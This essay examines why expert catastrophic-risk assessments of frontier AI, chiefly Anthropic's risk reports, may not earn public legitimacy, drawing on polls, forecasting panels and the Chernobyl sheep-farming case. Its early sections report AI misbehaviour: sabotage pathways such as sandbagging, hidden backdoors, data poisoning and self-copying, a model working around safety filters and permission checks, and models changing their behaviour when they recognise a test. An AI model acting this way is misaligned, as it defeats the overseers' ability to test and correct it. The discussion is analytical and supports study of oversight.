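# Why expert risk assessments of frontier AI may fail to earn public legitimacy

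## What an expert risk assessment of frontier AI is, and what legitimacy means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A risk assessment identifies possible harms and estimates how likely and how severe they are. The companies that build frontier models, along with a handful of outside evaluators and expert panels, now publish assessments of catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. Specialists do this work, and many of them are employed by the company whose model they assess. Almost no one else takes part, even though nearly everyone would share in the harm if the specialists were wrong. The people exposed to the risk may therefore not accept an assessment as a basis for decisions, even if it is right.

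### From a named harm to a release decision

On 9 November 2026 the US company Anthropic released one new model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the Fable version has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to the Mythos version. Anthropic also released a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, as "low". The AI commentator Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rating does not cover misuse by people, which Anthropic assesses separately.

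Most of the argument for calling the risk "low" predates the model. Anthropic made that argument at length in August, in its *Risk Report* (2026), and updates it for each new model.

Assessors first choose which harms to cover. Anthropic covers three in the report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out mass unemployment and misinformation because it confines the report to catastrophes. In the misalignment scenario, a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions, which makes a later disaster more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including deliberately poor work on safety research, backdoors hidden in code, poisoned training data for future models, and a model copying itself to outside computers. Assessors don't test for harms they haven't listed, so Anthropic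 has to argue separately that its list is sufficient.

Anthropic runs most of the tests itself, including an automated audit of the model's behaviour and monitoring of how its own staff use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the predecessor model, reported that such monitoring had found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, apparently to finish the user's task. METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates frontier models, also tested Mythos 5.2. It found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR was not paid for this work, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

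A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, an omission cheema (2026) criticised in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

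Estimating likelihood and severity is harder still, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Anthropic breaks the risk into pieces instead. It separates misalignment that its staff have already observed from two unknown kinds, one that would run through everything a model does and one that would surface only in particular contexts. The risk from each is roughly a product:

risk = (chance that the misalignment exists) × (harm it would do) × (chance that safeguards fail to stop it)

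The product is small if any one factor is small enough, and Anthropic relies on different factors in different cases. For misalignment already observed, the chance that it exists is plainly high, so the argument depends on the harm being low and the safeguards being likely to work. For pervasive misalignment that remains unknown, Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to mitigate a catastrophe, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic states the factors in words, not numbers, so the multiplication helps organise judgement but does not yield a figure.

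Much of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment, which is good evidence that there is none if the claim is true, but weak evidence if it is false. Anthropic lists this dependence first among the limitations of its argument, and also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

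The rating has risen over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic judged it "very low, but higher than for previous models" for its Claude Mythos Preview model. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised the rating to "low" after incidents in which AI models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had measured an increase in risk, and Anthropic attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty.

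For weapons and automated research, Anthropic compares its findings with capability thresholds. Each threshold is a stated model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, and it stands in for a level of risk. The lower biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, is the ability to give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background in making a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, is the ability to replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In one exercise, 16 participants used Mythos 5.2 to work on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 days without the model, up from 8.4 days for the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the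 model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the decision.

The disagreement over automated research was sharper. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the company checked for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development attributable to AI and did not find one. Anthropic again declined to treat the threshold as crossed for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz rejected that decision, citing an estimate METR had published days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The central estimate is just below a doubling and the range extends well above it, so the decision depends heavily on how sure one has to be before calling the threshold crossed.

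The last step is the decision on release, and the rating does not determine it. Anthropic announced in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it would not make the model generally available, although it rated the misalignment risk "very low". Seven months later, it made Fable 5.2 generally available with a rating one level worse. The two decisions are not fully comparable, because the April decision was driven by the model's hacking skill, and the November model had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Still, they show that a release depends on several risks, the available safeguards and what the company hopes to gain.

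Expert surveys and forecasts are the other main kind of assessment. Researchers ask a large group of AI specialists, or forecasters with good track records, how likely AI is to cause a defined catastrophe by a certain date, and report the median answer and the spread. The result is a number rather than a rating such as "low". It usually concerns AI as a whole rather than a particular model, and respondents rarely have to show their reasoning. No release depends directly on these estimates, but politicians and campaigners quote them far more often than system cards.

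### Assessing a risk and accepting it

Even if everyone agreed that the risk from Mythos 5.2 was "low", that would not settle whether to release it. Somebody would still have to decide how much risk is worth running, and for whose benefit. The level of risk that decision-makers are prepared to accept is their risk tolerance, which they set before comparing the risk with it.

The difference between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it is easy to miss, because "low" sounds like "acceptable". If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that killed ten million people, most people would call the probability low, but the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths. A better test of the model could not show whether any benefit justifies that toll. When one company both estimates the risk and decides whether to release the model, as Anthropic does, outsiders may find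 it hard to see where the estimate ends and the decision begins.

### Two senses of legitimacy

A decision-maker or procedure has descriptive legitimacy when people regard it as entitled to decide, even if they dislike the result. Pollsters can try to measure this. It has normative legitimacy when it is in fact entitled to decide by some moral or political standard, which no poll can settle. Either kind can exist without the other. A company might win wide deference by misleading people about its tests, and many people might reject the authority of a regulator with a sound mandate and fair procedures.

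Trust is different from legitimacy. To trust an assessor is to expect it to be competent and honest. A person may trust Anthropic's staff to report their tests truthfully and still deny that a private company has the right to decide how much risk of catastrophe the rest of the world should bear. Conversely, citizens who think a minister is incompetent often accept the minister's right to make the decision.

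Agreement concerns the content of a decision. A programmer who is delighted with Fable 5.2 agrees with its release, but she might not have respected Anthropic's authority to withhold it. Acquiescence is weaker than agreement. Most people have never heard of a system card, and many who have see no practical way to object, so they put up with the outcome and their silence can be mistaken for consent. Descriptive legitimacy is easiest to see when a decision goes against someone and they accept it because they believe the decision-maker had the right to make it, not merely because resistance is hopeless.

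### Three ways to fail

People sometimes disbelieve a reassuring assessment. The clearest AI example so far involves specialists rather than the general public. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, with access to material the public could not see. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, citing significant problems with its analytical rigour. The conclusion may still be true, but a lay reader who dismisses it is not being irrational if experts with privileged access were not persuaded.

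An alarming assessment can also fail to persuade people. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. Critics, including some AI researchers, dismissed it as hype or as a distraction from harms that AI was already causing. It was easier to dismiss because it was a warning rather than a worked-out assessment. Still, the signatories' expertise did not persuade these critics, and sceptics could attribute the warning to the signatories' commercial interests.

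People can also accept an estimate but reject the decision based on it. The campaign group PauseAI does this when it cites AI experts' probabilities of catastrophe as grounds for halting the development of more powerful models. Some of those experts work at companies that are still building such models. The two sides may agree on the probability but disagree about whether anyone is entitled to take that risk on behalf of others. More testing could help when people disbelieve an estimate, and perhaps when they dismiss it, but not when they accept it and object to the decision.

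### The case for correctness and elected government

One can reasonably doubt that experts need public acceptance at all. Airline passengers do not vote on how much metal fatigue a wing may have, and few could name the body that certified the aircraft. They are safe because the engineers got it right. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's estimate is correct and its safeguards work, people are protected whether or not they believe the estimate. An assessor who seeks approval may even do worse, by shading the findings towards what the audience wants to hear. Where a decision does need authority over other people, elected legislatures can provide it by setting rules and handing the technical work to agencies, and voters can remove the legislators. Some of this already exists for frontier AI. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for regimes that include California's Transparency in Frontier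 AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The argument is strong, though more so about authority than about correctness. Aviation regulators can check their estimates against millions of flights. Nobody can check a "low" risk rating for frontier AI that way, and for years a correct rating and a lucky one would look the same, so outsiders can only judge the assessors and their procedure. Elected governments could supply the authority, but so far they have mostly required developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. Developers still choose many of the thresholds. In August 2026, Anthropic revised two of its own, for automated research and for novel weapons. If a legislature set those thresholds, the complaint that a company decides alone would lose much of its force among that legislature's voters, but not in other countries, whose people would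 be exposed to the same catastrophe without a vote on the rules.

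## What the public and the experts each believe about AI risk

People may disbelieve an expert estimate, or they may accept it and object to the decision. Telling which is happening requires comparing the public's estimate of the risk with the experts'. In the most direct recent comparison, the public's estimate was lower, contrary to the common assumption that ordinary people think AI is more dangerous than specialists do.

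### Probabilities from a forecasting panel

The comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) answer the same questions about the future of AI. The experts come from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy research (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The first three waves included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

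In the ninth wave of its survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median probability of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, while the public's figure was 35%. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035. They most often had in mind a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

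For catastrophic risk this is a low bar, since one crashed airliner would clear it. The institute set a far higher one in another question, about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths. Experts answered for two scenarios. Under slow progress AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert's probabilities were:

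| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimate is five times as high under rapid progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would first frighten governments into adopting protective rules.

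Quoting the 62% as the experts' probability of catastrophe overstates it many times over. The institute's summary includes no estimate from the public for the larger catastrophe. The public was less alarmed than the experts about the smaller event, but it may not be less alarmed about mass death.

Part of the gap may come from different expectations about the technology. In the panel's earlier waves, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Experts gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the public gave 22%. Someone who expects AI to remain a modest tool has less reason to expect it to bring down a power grid. If this explanation is right, the public's lower figure reflects doubts about how powerful AI will become, and doesn't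 necessarily mean that people are confident developers can control it.

### Concern, pace and regulation in the polls

Pollsters mostly ask people how they feel about AI and what they want done about it, and on these questions the public sounds much more worried. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Support for rules was even higher, with 91% saying it was important for the United States to establish guardrails and 86% saying AI developers should be required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

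Quinnipiac also offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Slowing down was the most popular, with 47%. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Less than a quarter chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, similarly found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, and that most worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

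In February, 63% of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and a YouGov poll found the same share. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the figure was 64% in late September, in a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Only 8% in that survey thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

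Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but how much more depends on the question. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, while similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep it under human control. The gap is slightly wider on how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious in September. Republicans who don't consider the risks very serious may still want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats thought in June and July that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The parties disagree about international rules. In a May poll by Fox News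 (2026), six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act alone.

### The gap over benefits

The public is more pessimistic than experts about what AI will do for people. The main evidence comes from Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October of that year for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, a yearly compilation of data on AI, repeats the comparison. 84% of the experts but only 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. For school education, the figures were 61% and 24%. While 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a third of the experts expected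 little change and 19% expected more.

These answers were published in 2026 but are more than two years old, and American opinion of AI has since become more negative. In 2026 nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Nearly eight in ten expected it to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. Americans were more optimistic about medical research. In the Annenberg survey's spring wave, 57% expected AI to be good for it and 16% expected it to be bad.

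### Lower estimates and stricter demands

On the panel's question, the public considers a major AI disaster less likely than the experts do (35% versus 62%), yet large majorities want developers to slow down and meet stricter rules. If the public wanted this mainly because it exaggerated the danger, we would expect its figure to be higher than the experts'.

The gap over benefits may explain the puzzle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI disaster would do 100 units of harm. An expert who gives it a 62% chance expects 62 units of harm, but will still favour going ahead if they put the benefits at 80. Someone who gives it a 35% chance expects 35 units of harm, but will oppose going ahead if they put the benefits at 20, despite seeing less risk than the expert. Few people reason this explicitly, and no one in these surveys answered all the questions the calculation needs. But the example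 shows that wanting tighter limits on AI is weak evidence that someone overestimates the chance of disaster.

The puzzle might still be an artefact of survey design. Wording certainly affects the results. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, well above the Gallup figure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center let people answer that AI's positive and negative effects on the country would be equal, and 35% did, leaving 39% who expected a negative effect. Support for regulation also varies. In Rutgers' August report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% preferred strict regulation because of AI's risks over minimal regulation to promote innovation. That is far below Quinnipiac's 86% for safety standards, but it is still a majority and more than twice the 25% who wanted minimal regulation.

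Probability estimates are more sensitive to the format of the question. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), which concerned an earlier tournament by the same institute, one reader pointed out that the public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An effect that large makes any numerical public estimate of extinction risk nearly worthless. It matters less for the LEAP comparison, because neither group considers the smaller event remote, and switching to odds would be more likely to lower the public's 35% than to raise it above 62%. It is unclear whether the switch would also lower the experts' answers.

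The samples also differ. AP-NORC, Pew and Annenberg use panels designed to represent the adult population. Murphy and colleagues drew their public from people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies through an online platform. They then recruited extra Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended at high school, and weighted the answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for age or party, but probably not for the patience to spend half an hour on a forecasting survey. Online samples can mislead about AI in particular. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* gives evidence of this by comparing 1,510 adults from the online platform Prolific with 1,099 from the polling company Ipsos in late 2024, although LEAP uses a different platform. However, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference in expected AI progress between the more and less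 accurate forecasters among their public.

The experts surveyed may also be unrepresentative. In LEAP's first wave, 28% of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic AI risk, compared with 14% of those the researchers had invited. Correcting for this made no meaningful difference to the early results, but those results concerned AI's progress and adoption more than its dangers. The superforecasters provide stronger evidence that the high estimates of harm don't simply reflect this imbalance, because they were chosen for their skill at forecasting geopolitical events rather than for their views on AI, and they gave the highest probability of all. Pew Research Center surveyed a different group of experts and left their answers unweighted because there is no definitive list of AI experts to weight them against. The contrast between the optimism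 in Pew's survey and the high estimates of harm in LEAP may therefore partly reflect differences in who took part.

Almost all of this evidence is American. In the international surveys that the AI Index compiles, optimism about AI is very high in Indonesia and China and among the lowest in Japan. The puzzle may look different in these countries, or may not exist.

Americans' answers to survey questions about AI are steadier than one would expect if they were guessing. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer, and their two answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed, from 65% to 68%, and 63% of heavy AI users also thought so. Still, about a quarter of Americans may well answer without having thought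 about AI, since 24% in the summer survey had heard little or nothing about it. Views on local matters were also less settled, with opposition to new data centres nearby rising from 49% to 61% in about four months. The surveys cannot establish how much people would give up for stricter rules, because respondents can support safety standards "even if" they slow development without having to give anything up.

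The most serious difficulty is that people can worry about an outcome without thinking it likely. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI *could* threaten human survival. A person who puts the chance at 1% can sensibly answer "very concerned", as most people would be about a 1% chance of their house burning down tonight. The median LEAP expert, who puts the chance of mass death by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid, might well give the same answer. The 73% figure therefore shows neither that the public overestimates the risk nor that its estimate is modest.

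Not everyone who wants AI to slow down is thinking of catastrophe. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the AP-NORC survey, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% called guardrails very important, but only 38% were very concerned about human survival. Many people evidently want guardrails for other reasons, which may include jobs, widespread distrust of those who run AI companies, and misuse by other people, which worried more of them than autonomous AI did.

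The available evidence suggests that the American public considers an AI disaster causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage less likely than experts do, at 35% compared with 62%. There is no comparable public figure from 2026 for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The public's demand for stricter limits does not show that people have either probability wrong. A government campaign that persuaded the public to accept the experts' estimate for the smaller disaster would raise people's estimate of the danger, and it is hard to see why that would make them more willing to let development continue at its present speed.

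## Why better explanation does not settle the dispute

The polls give some reason to doubt that developers of frontier AI could persuade objectors to accept their test results by explaining the tests better. Americans put the chance of a serious AI disaster below the experts' estimate and still wanted stricter limits. Scientists and officials often attribute public resistance to a technology to a lack of knowledge, and researchers have tested this idea on other technologies for decades and recently on AI.

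### The deficit model

Social scientists call this idea the deficit model. It holds that most people know little science, so they fear what they do not understand or fill the gap with mistaken beliefs, and therefore oppose technologies that specialists consider acceptable. On this view, teaching them the facts reduces their fear and moves their judgement towards that of the specialists. The name is somewhat pejorative, as Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, and people who reason this way rarely apply it to themselves.

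Critics often cite *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The committee behind it, led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer, complained that some people seemed to want nuclear power stations to be free of risk, when every choice involves a balance of risks. It noted that a 1-in-100,000 chance of deformity from whooping-cough vaccine caused considerable concern, while parents who knew they had a 1-in-10 chance of an abnormal child were often willing to take it. The committee thought a major cause of such contradictions was the mistaken belief that science can deliver absolute safety, along with ignorance of how dangerous different activities are. But the parents wanted a child, so their willingness may reflect what they stood to gain rather than confusion about numbers.

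The committee was more careful than its critics sometimes allow. It granted that beliefs about the power of large organisations might also play a part, that wider understanding would not automatically produce a consensus, and that society as a whole had to decide whether an end justified the means. It also had little evidence. Nearly everyone who made a submission worked in science, and they all agreed that the public understood too little. Most published surveys measured attitudes rather than understanding. A 1982 American survey did fit the model: 90% of the best-informed and most interested fifth of respondents thought the benefits of research had outweighed the harms, compared with 66% of the least engaged three-fifths. But the pollsters had sorted people by interest and knowledge together, so nobody could tell which made the difference.

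In debates about AI, people on opposing sides expect the public to agree with them once it understands the issue. A developer may believe that the public would accept a release if it understood the safeguards, while a campaigner may believe that it would demand a halt if it understood the arguments about extinction.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The best-known evidence against the model comes from hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whose land received fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The sociologist Brian Wynne described long interviews with them in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992).

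Rain brought down fallout from Chernobyl in early May 1986. Ministers and government scientists at first dismissed its effects as negligible. However, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on 13 May the agriculture ministry found 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, above the official limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and told farmers that the ban would last three weeks. Few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August, so most farmers could tolerate a ban of that length.

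The government first set the ban at three weeks because lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. After 21 days, a lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would be down to about 450, well under the limit, if it took in no more. The scientists assumed it would not, because in the lowland clay they had studied, caesium binds to the soil and cannot enter new grass. But the fells are mostly acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

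The mistake partly reflected a gap in knowledge. *Thirty years after the Chernobyl accident* (2016) lists the long-term availability of caesium among the subjects in which radioecology advanced significantly because of the accident. But some ecologists told Wynne that they had known at the time and had warned the government. Either way, officials confidently gave the farmers a date without mentioning that it depended on an assumption about their soil.

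Scientists then advised farmers to hold on to their lambs, because the contamination would soon fall. Farmers who followed this advice faced extra costs and lost compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period. Those who sold had to accept a collapsed price for sheep marked as contaminated. Many lowland farmers bought the marked animals cheaply, kept them on their own land until the caesium cleared, and resold them at a large profit.

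Much of the advice failed because the scientists did not know how hill farming works. "They think a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe," one farmer said. The scientists suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, but valley grass is so scarce that the flocks would have stripped it within days and harmed the next year's breeding. One official mentioned straw as a feed, which the farmers knew their sheep would not eat. To test whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the ground would reduce contamination, scientists fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open fells would lose condition in an enclosure and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

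The dispute widened when farmers began to doubt that the caesium came from Chernobyl. The lasting contamination lay in a crescent close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex where a reactor fire in 1957 had released caesium over much the same hills. Scientists replied that they could identify the source by the ratio of two caesium isotopes, which was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. Many farmers did not believe them. When Wynne's team asked why, the farmers talked about the secrecy surrounding the 1957 fire. They had also asked the ministry for pre-1986 measurements from the fell tops, but it had sent figures for the coast. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl and the rest from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

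In Wynne's account, the farmers lost confidence in the experts because they judged them on reasonable grounds: whether their predictions had come true, whether they had listened to people who knew the land, whether they admitted mistakes, and whom they worked for. Learning radiochemistry would not have changed the farmers' judgment. Wynne also argues that the farmers experienced the advice as a threat to their identity as a community of specialists. That is harder to establish from interviews, and most of what the farmers said has a simpler explanation, which is that the experts had been certain, had been wrong and had not admitted it.

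A defender of better explanation can fairly reply that the farmers received bad information, which tells us little about how they would have responded to good information. Correct information about soil chemistry in June 1986 would have prevented much of the trouble. There is also a selection problem. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book modelled on Wynne's study, calls it "hardly surprising" that people interviewed after a local environmental problem distrusted experts. The isotope evidence partly answers the first objection. The method was sound, but officials drew too strong a conclusion from it, and farmers who could not check the method had only the officials' record to go by.

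The restrictions lasted 26 years. Nisbet, a radiation-protection scientist who worked on alternatives to them in the 1990s, reports that local relations improved once farmers helped take the measurements and discussed the results with the monitoring teams. The farmers came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who were open about what they did not know, but still mistrusted central government. When the Food Standards Agency lifted the last restrictions in June 2012, it had calculated that the people most exposed through eating the lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, below the reference level of 1. Consumers made no adverse comments to the agency. So a risk estimate could reassure people, at least after years of measurements that farmers had seen for themselves.

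The comparison with frontier AI partly favors the developers. Anthropic's risk report states the assumption its argument most depends on, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, while the ministry never stated its assumption about the soil. But the farmers could see within weeks that the forecast had failed, and a wrong assumption about covert capabilities might not be discovered until it had led to serious harm.

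### What surveys find about knowledge and attitudes

One case cannot show how knowledge and attitudes are related in general. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Most of the surveys included a short quiz with true-or-false items, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and questions about whether science does more good than harm. The study estimated how strongly quiz scores were associated with favourable attitudes among people of the same age, sex and level of education.

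Across all subjects, the link between knowledge and attitudes was positive but small. The standardised coefficient was 0.08, meaning that someone whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average had an attitude only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. The coefficient was 0.14 for general knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole. It was about as high for nuclear power, which counts against the view that the model fails wherever a technology is controversial. It was roughly zero for genetically modified food and slightly negative for environmental science. But people who knew more about biology and genetics did tend to view modified food more favourably, so knowledge seems to matter more when it concerns the technology in question.

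Sturgis and colleagues extended the test to 144 countries, using a 2018 survey of 149,014 people. The link was positive in every country except Morocco, and its average strength, 0.16, was close to the earlier figure. They acknowledge that their measure of knowledge was weak. It was based on whether people thought studying diseases was part of science, said they had understood a definition of science that the interviewer read out, and had heard of vaccines. The attitude questions were also general, and mostly concerned whether scientists' work benefits people.

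The deficit model is therefore partly right. People who know more science tend to think better of it, almost everywhere. But the link is so weak that it leaves nearly all the differences between people unexplained. The surveys also cannot show whether knowledge causes approval, because people who already like science may learn more about it. And people who think well of science in general may not accept a particular risk. A physicist, for example, may think highly of science and still oppose the release of a frontier model.

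### When knowledge goes with polarisation

Groups can move in opposite directions even when the average is close to zero. In the standard example, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues asked roughly 1,500 American adults how serious a risk climate change posed, and tested their scientific knowledge and numeracy. The people with the highest scores were slightly less worried than average. If lack of knowledge explained the public's doubts, they should have been the most worried, as climate scientists were.

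Kahan and colleagues also asked people about their values. Among those who favoured equality and collective action, concern about the climate was high and rose slightly with scientific knowledge and numeracy. Among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, concern fell as knowledge and numeracy rose. The most scientifically literate members of the two groups therefore disagreed the most.

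Kahan attributes this to cultural cognition, people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. One person's opinion makes no measurable difference to the climate, but that person can lose friends and standing by holding an opinion their group rejects. People who are good at handling evidence may therefore use that skill to defend what their group already believes.

A survey cannot establish that mechanism, so Kahan and other colleagues ran an experiment. They showed about 1,100 Americans a table of invented results about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and asked what it meant. The raw counts suggested the wrong answer, so people had to compare proportions to get the right one. More numerate people did better on the skin cream question whatever their politics. On the handgun question they did better mainly when the right answer fit their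 political views, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing that last result. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, nationally representative US sample, and other attempts have had mixed results. Polarisation among well-informed people also has less damning explanations. They may know better than others what their own side thinks, or they may judge new evidence in light of their existing beliefs, which is often sensible.

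The survey pattern is better supported than the explanation for it. Sturgis and colleagues consider it well established that values alter the link between knowledge and attitudes. In some studies of contested subjects, people in the population as a whole who know more tend to view the subject more favourably, but among conservatives or religious people, those who know more view it no differently or less favourably.

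AI may not follow the same course. Democrats worry about it more than Republicans do, but similar shares of both want the government to keep it under human control. As long as people's views on AI catastrophe do not identify them with one camp, they have little social reason to resist an explanation. That could change if the parties took opposite sides on the danger, and clearer risk reports might then do little to bring them together.

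### Three experiments with AI risk

Direct evidence on AI is newer and thinner. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. He spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions.

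Before and after the event, people chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, on the assumption that developers proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% if one takes the midpoints. That overstates the change. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. A median can jump a whole band when a few people near the middle move. Those who were new to the arguments moved most:

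| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Higher afterwards | Unchanged | Lower afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
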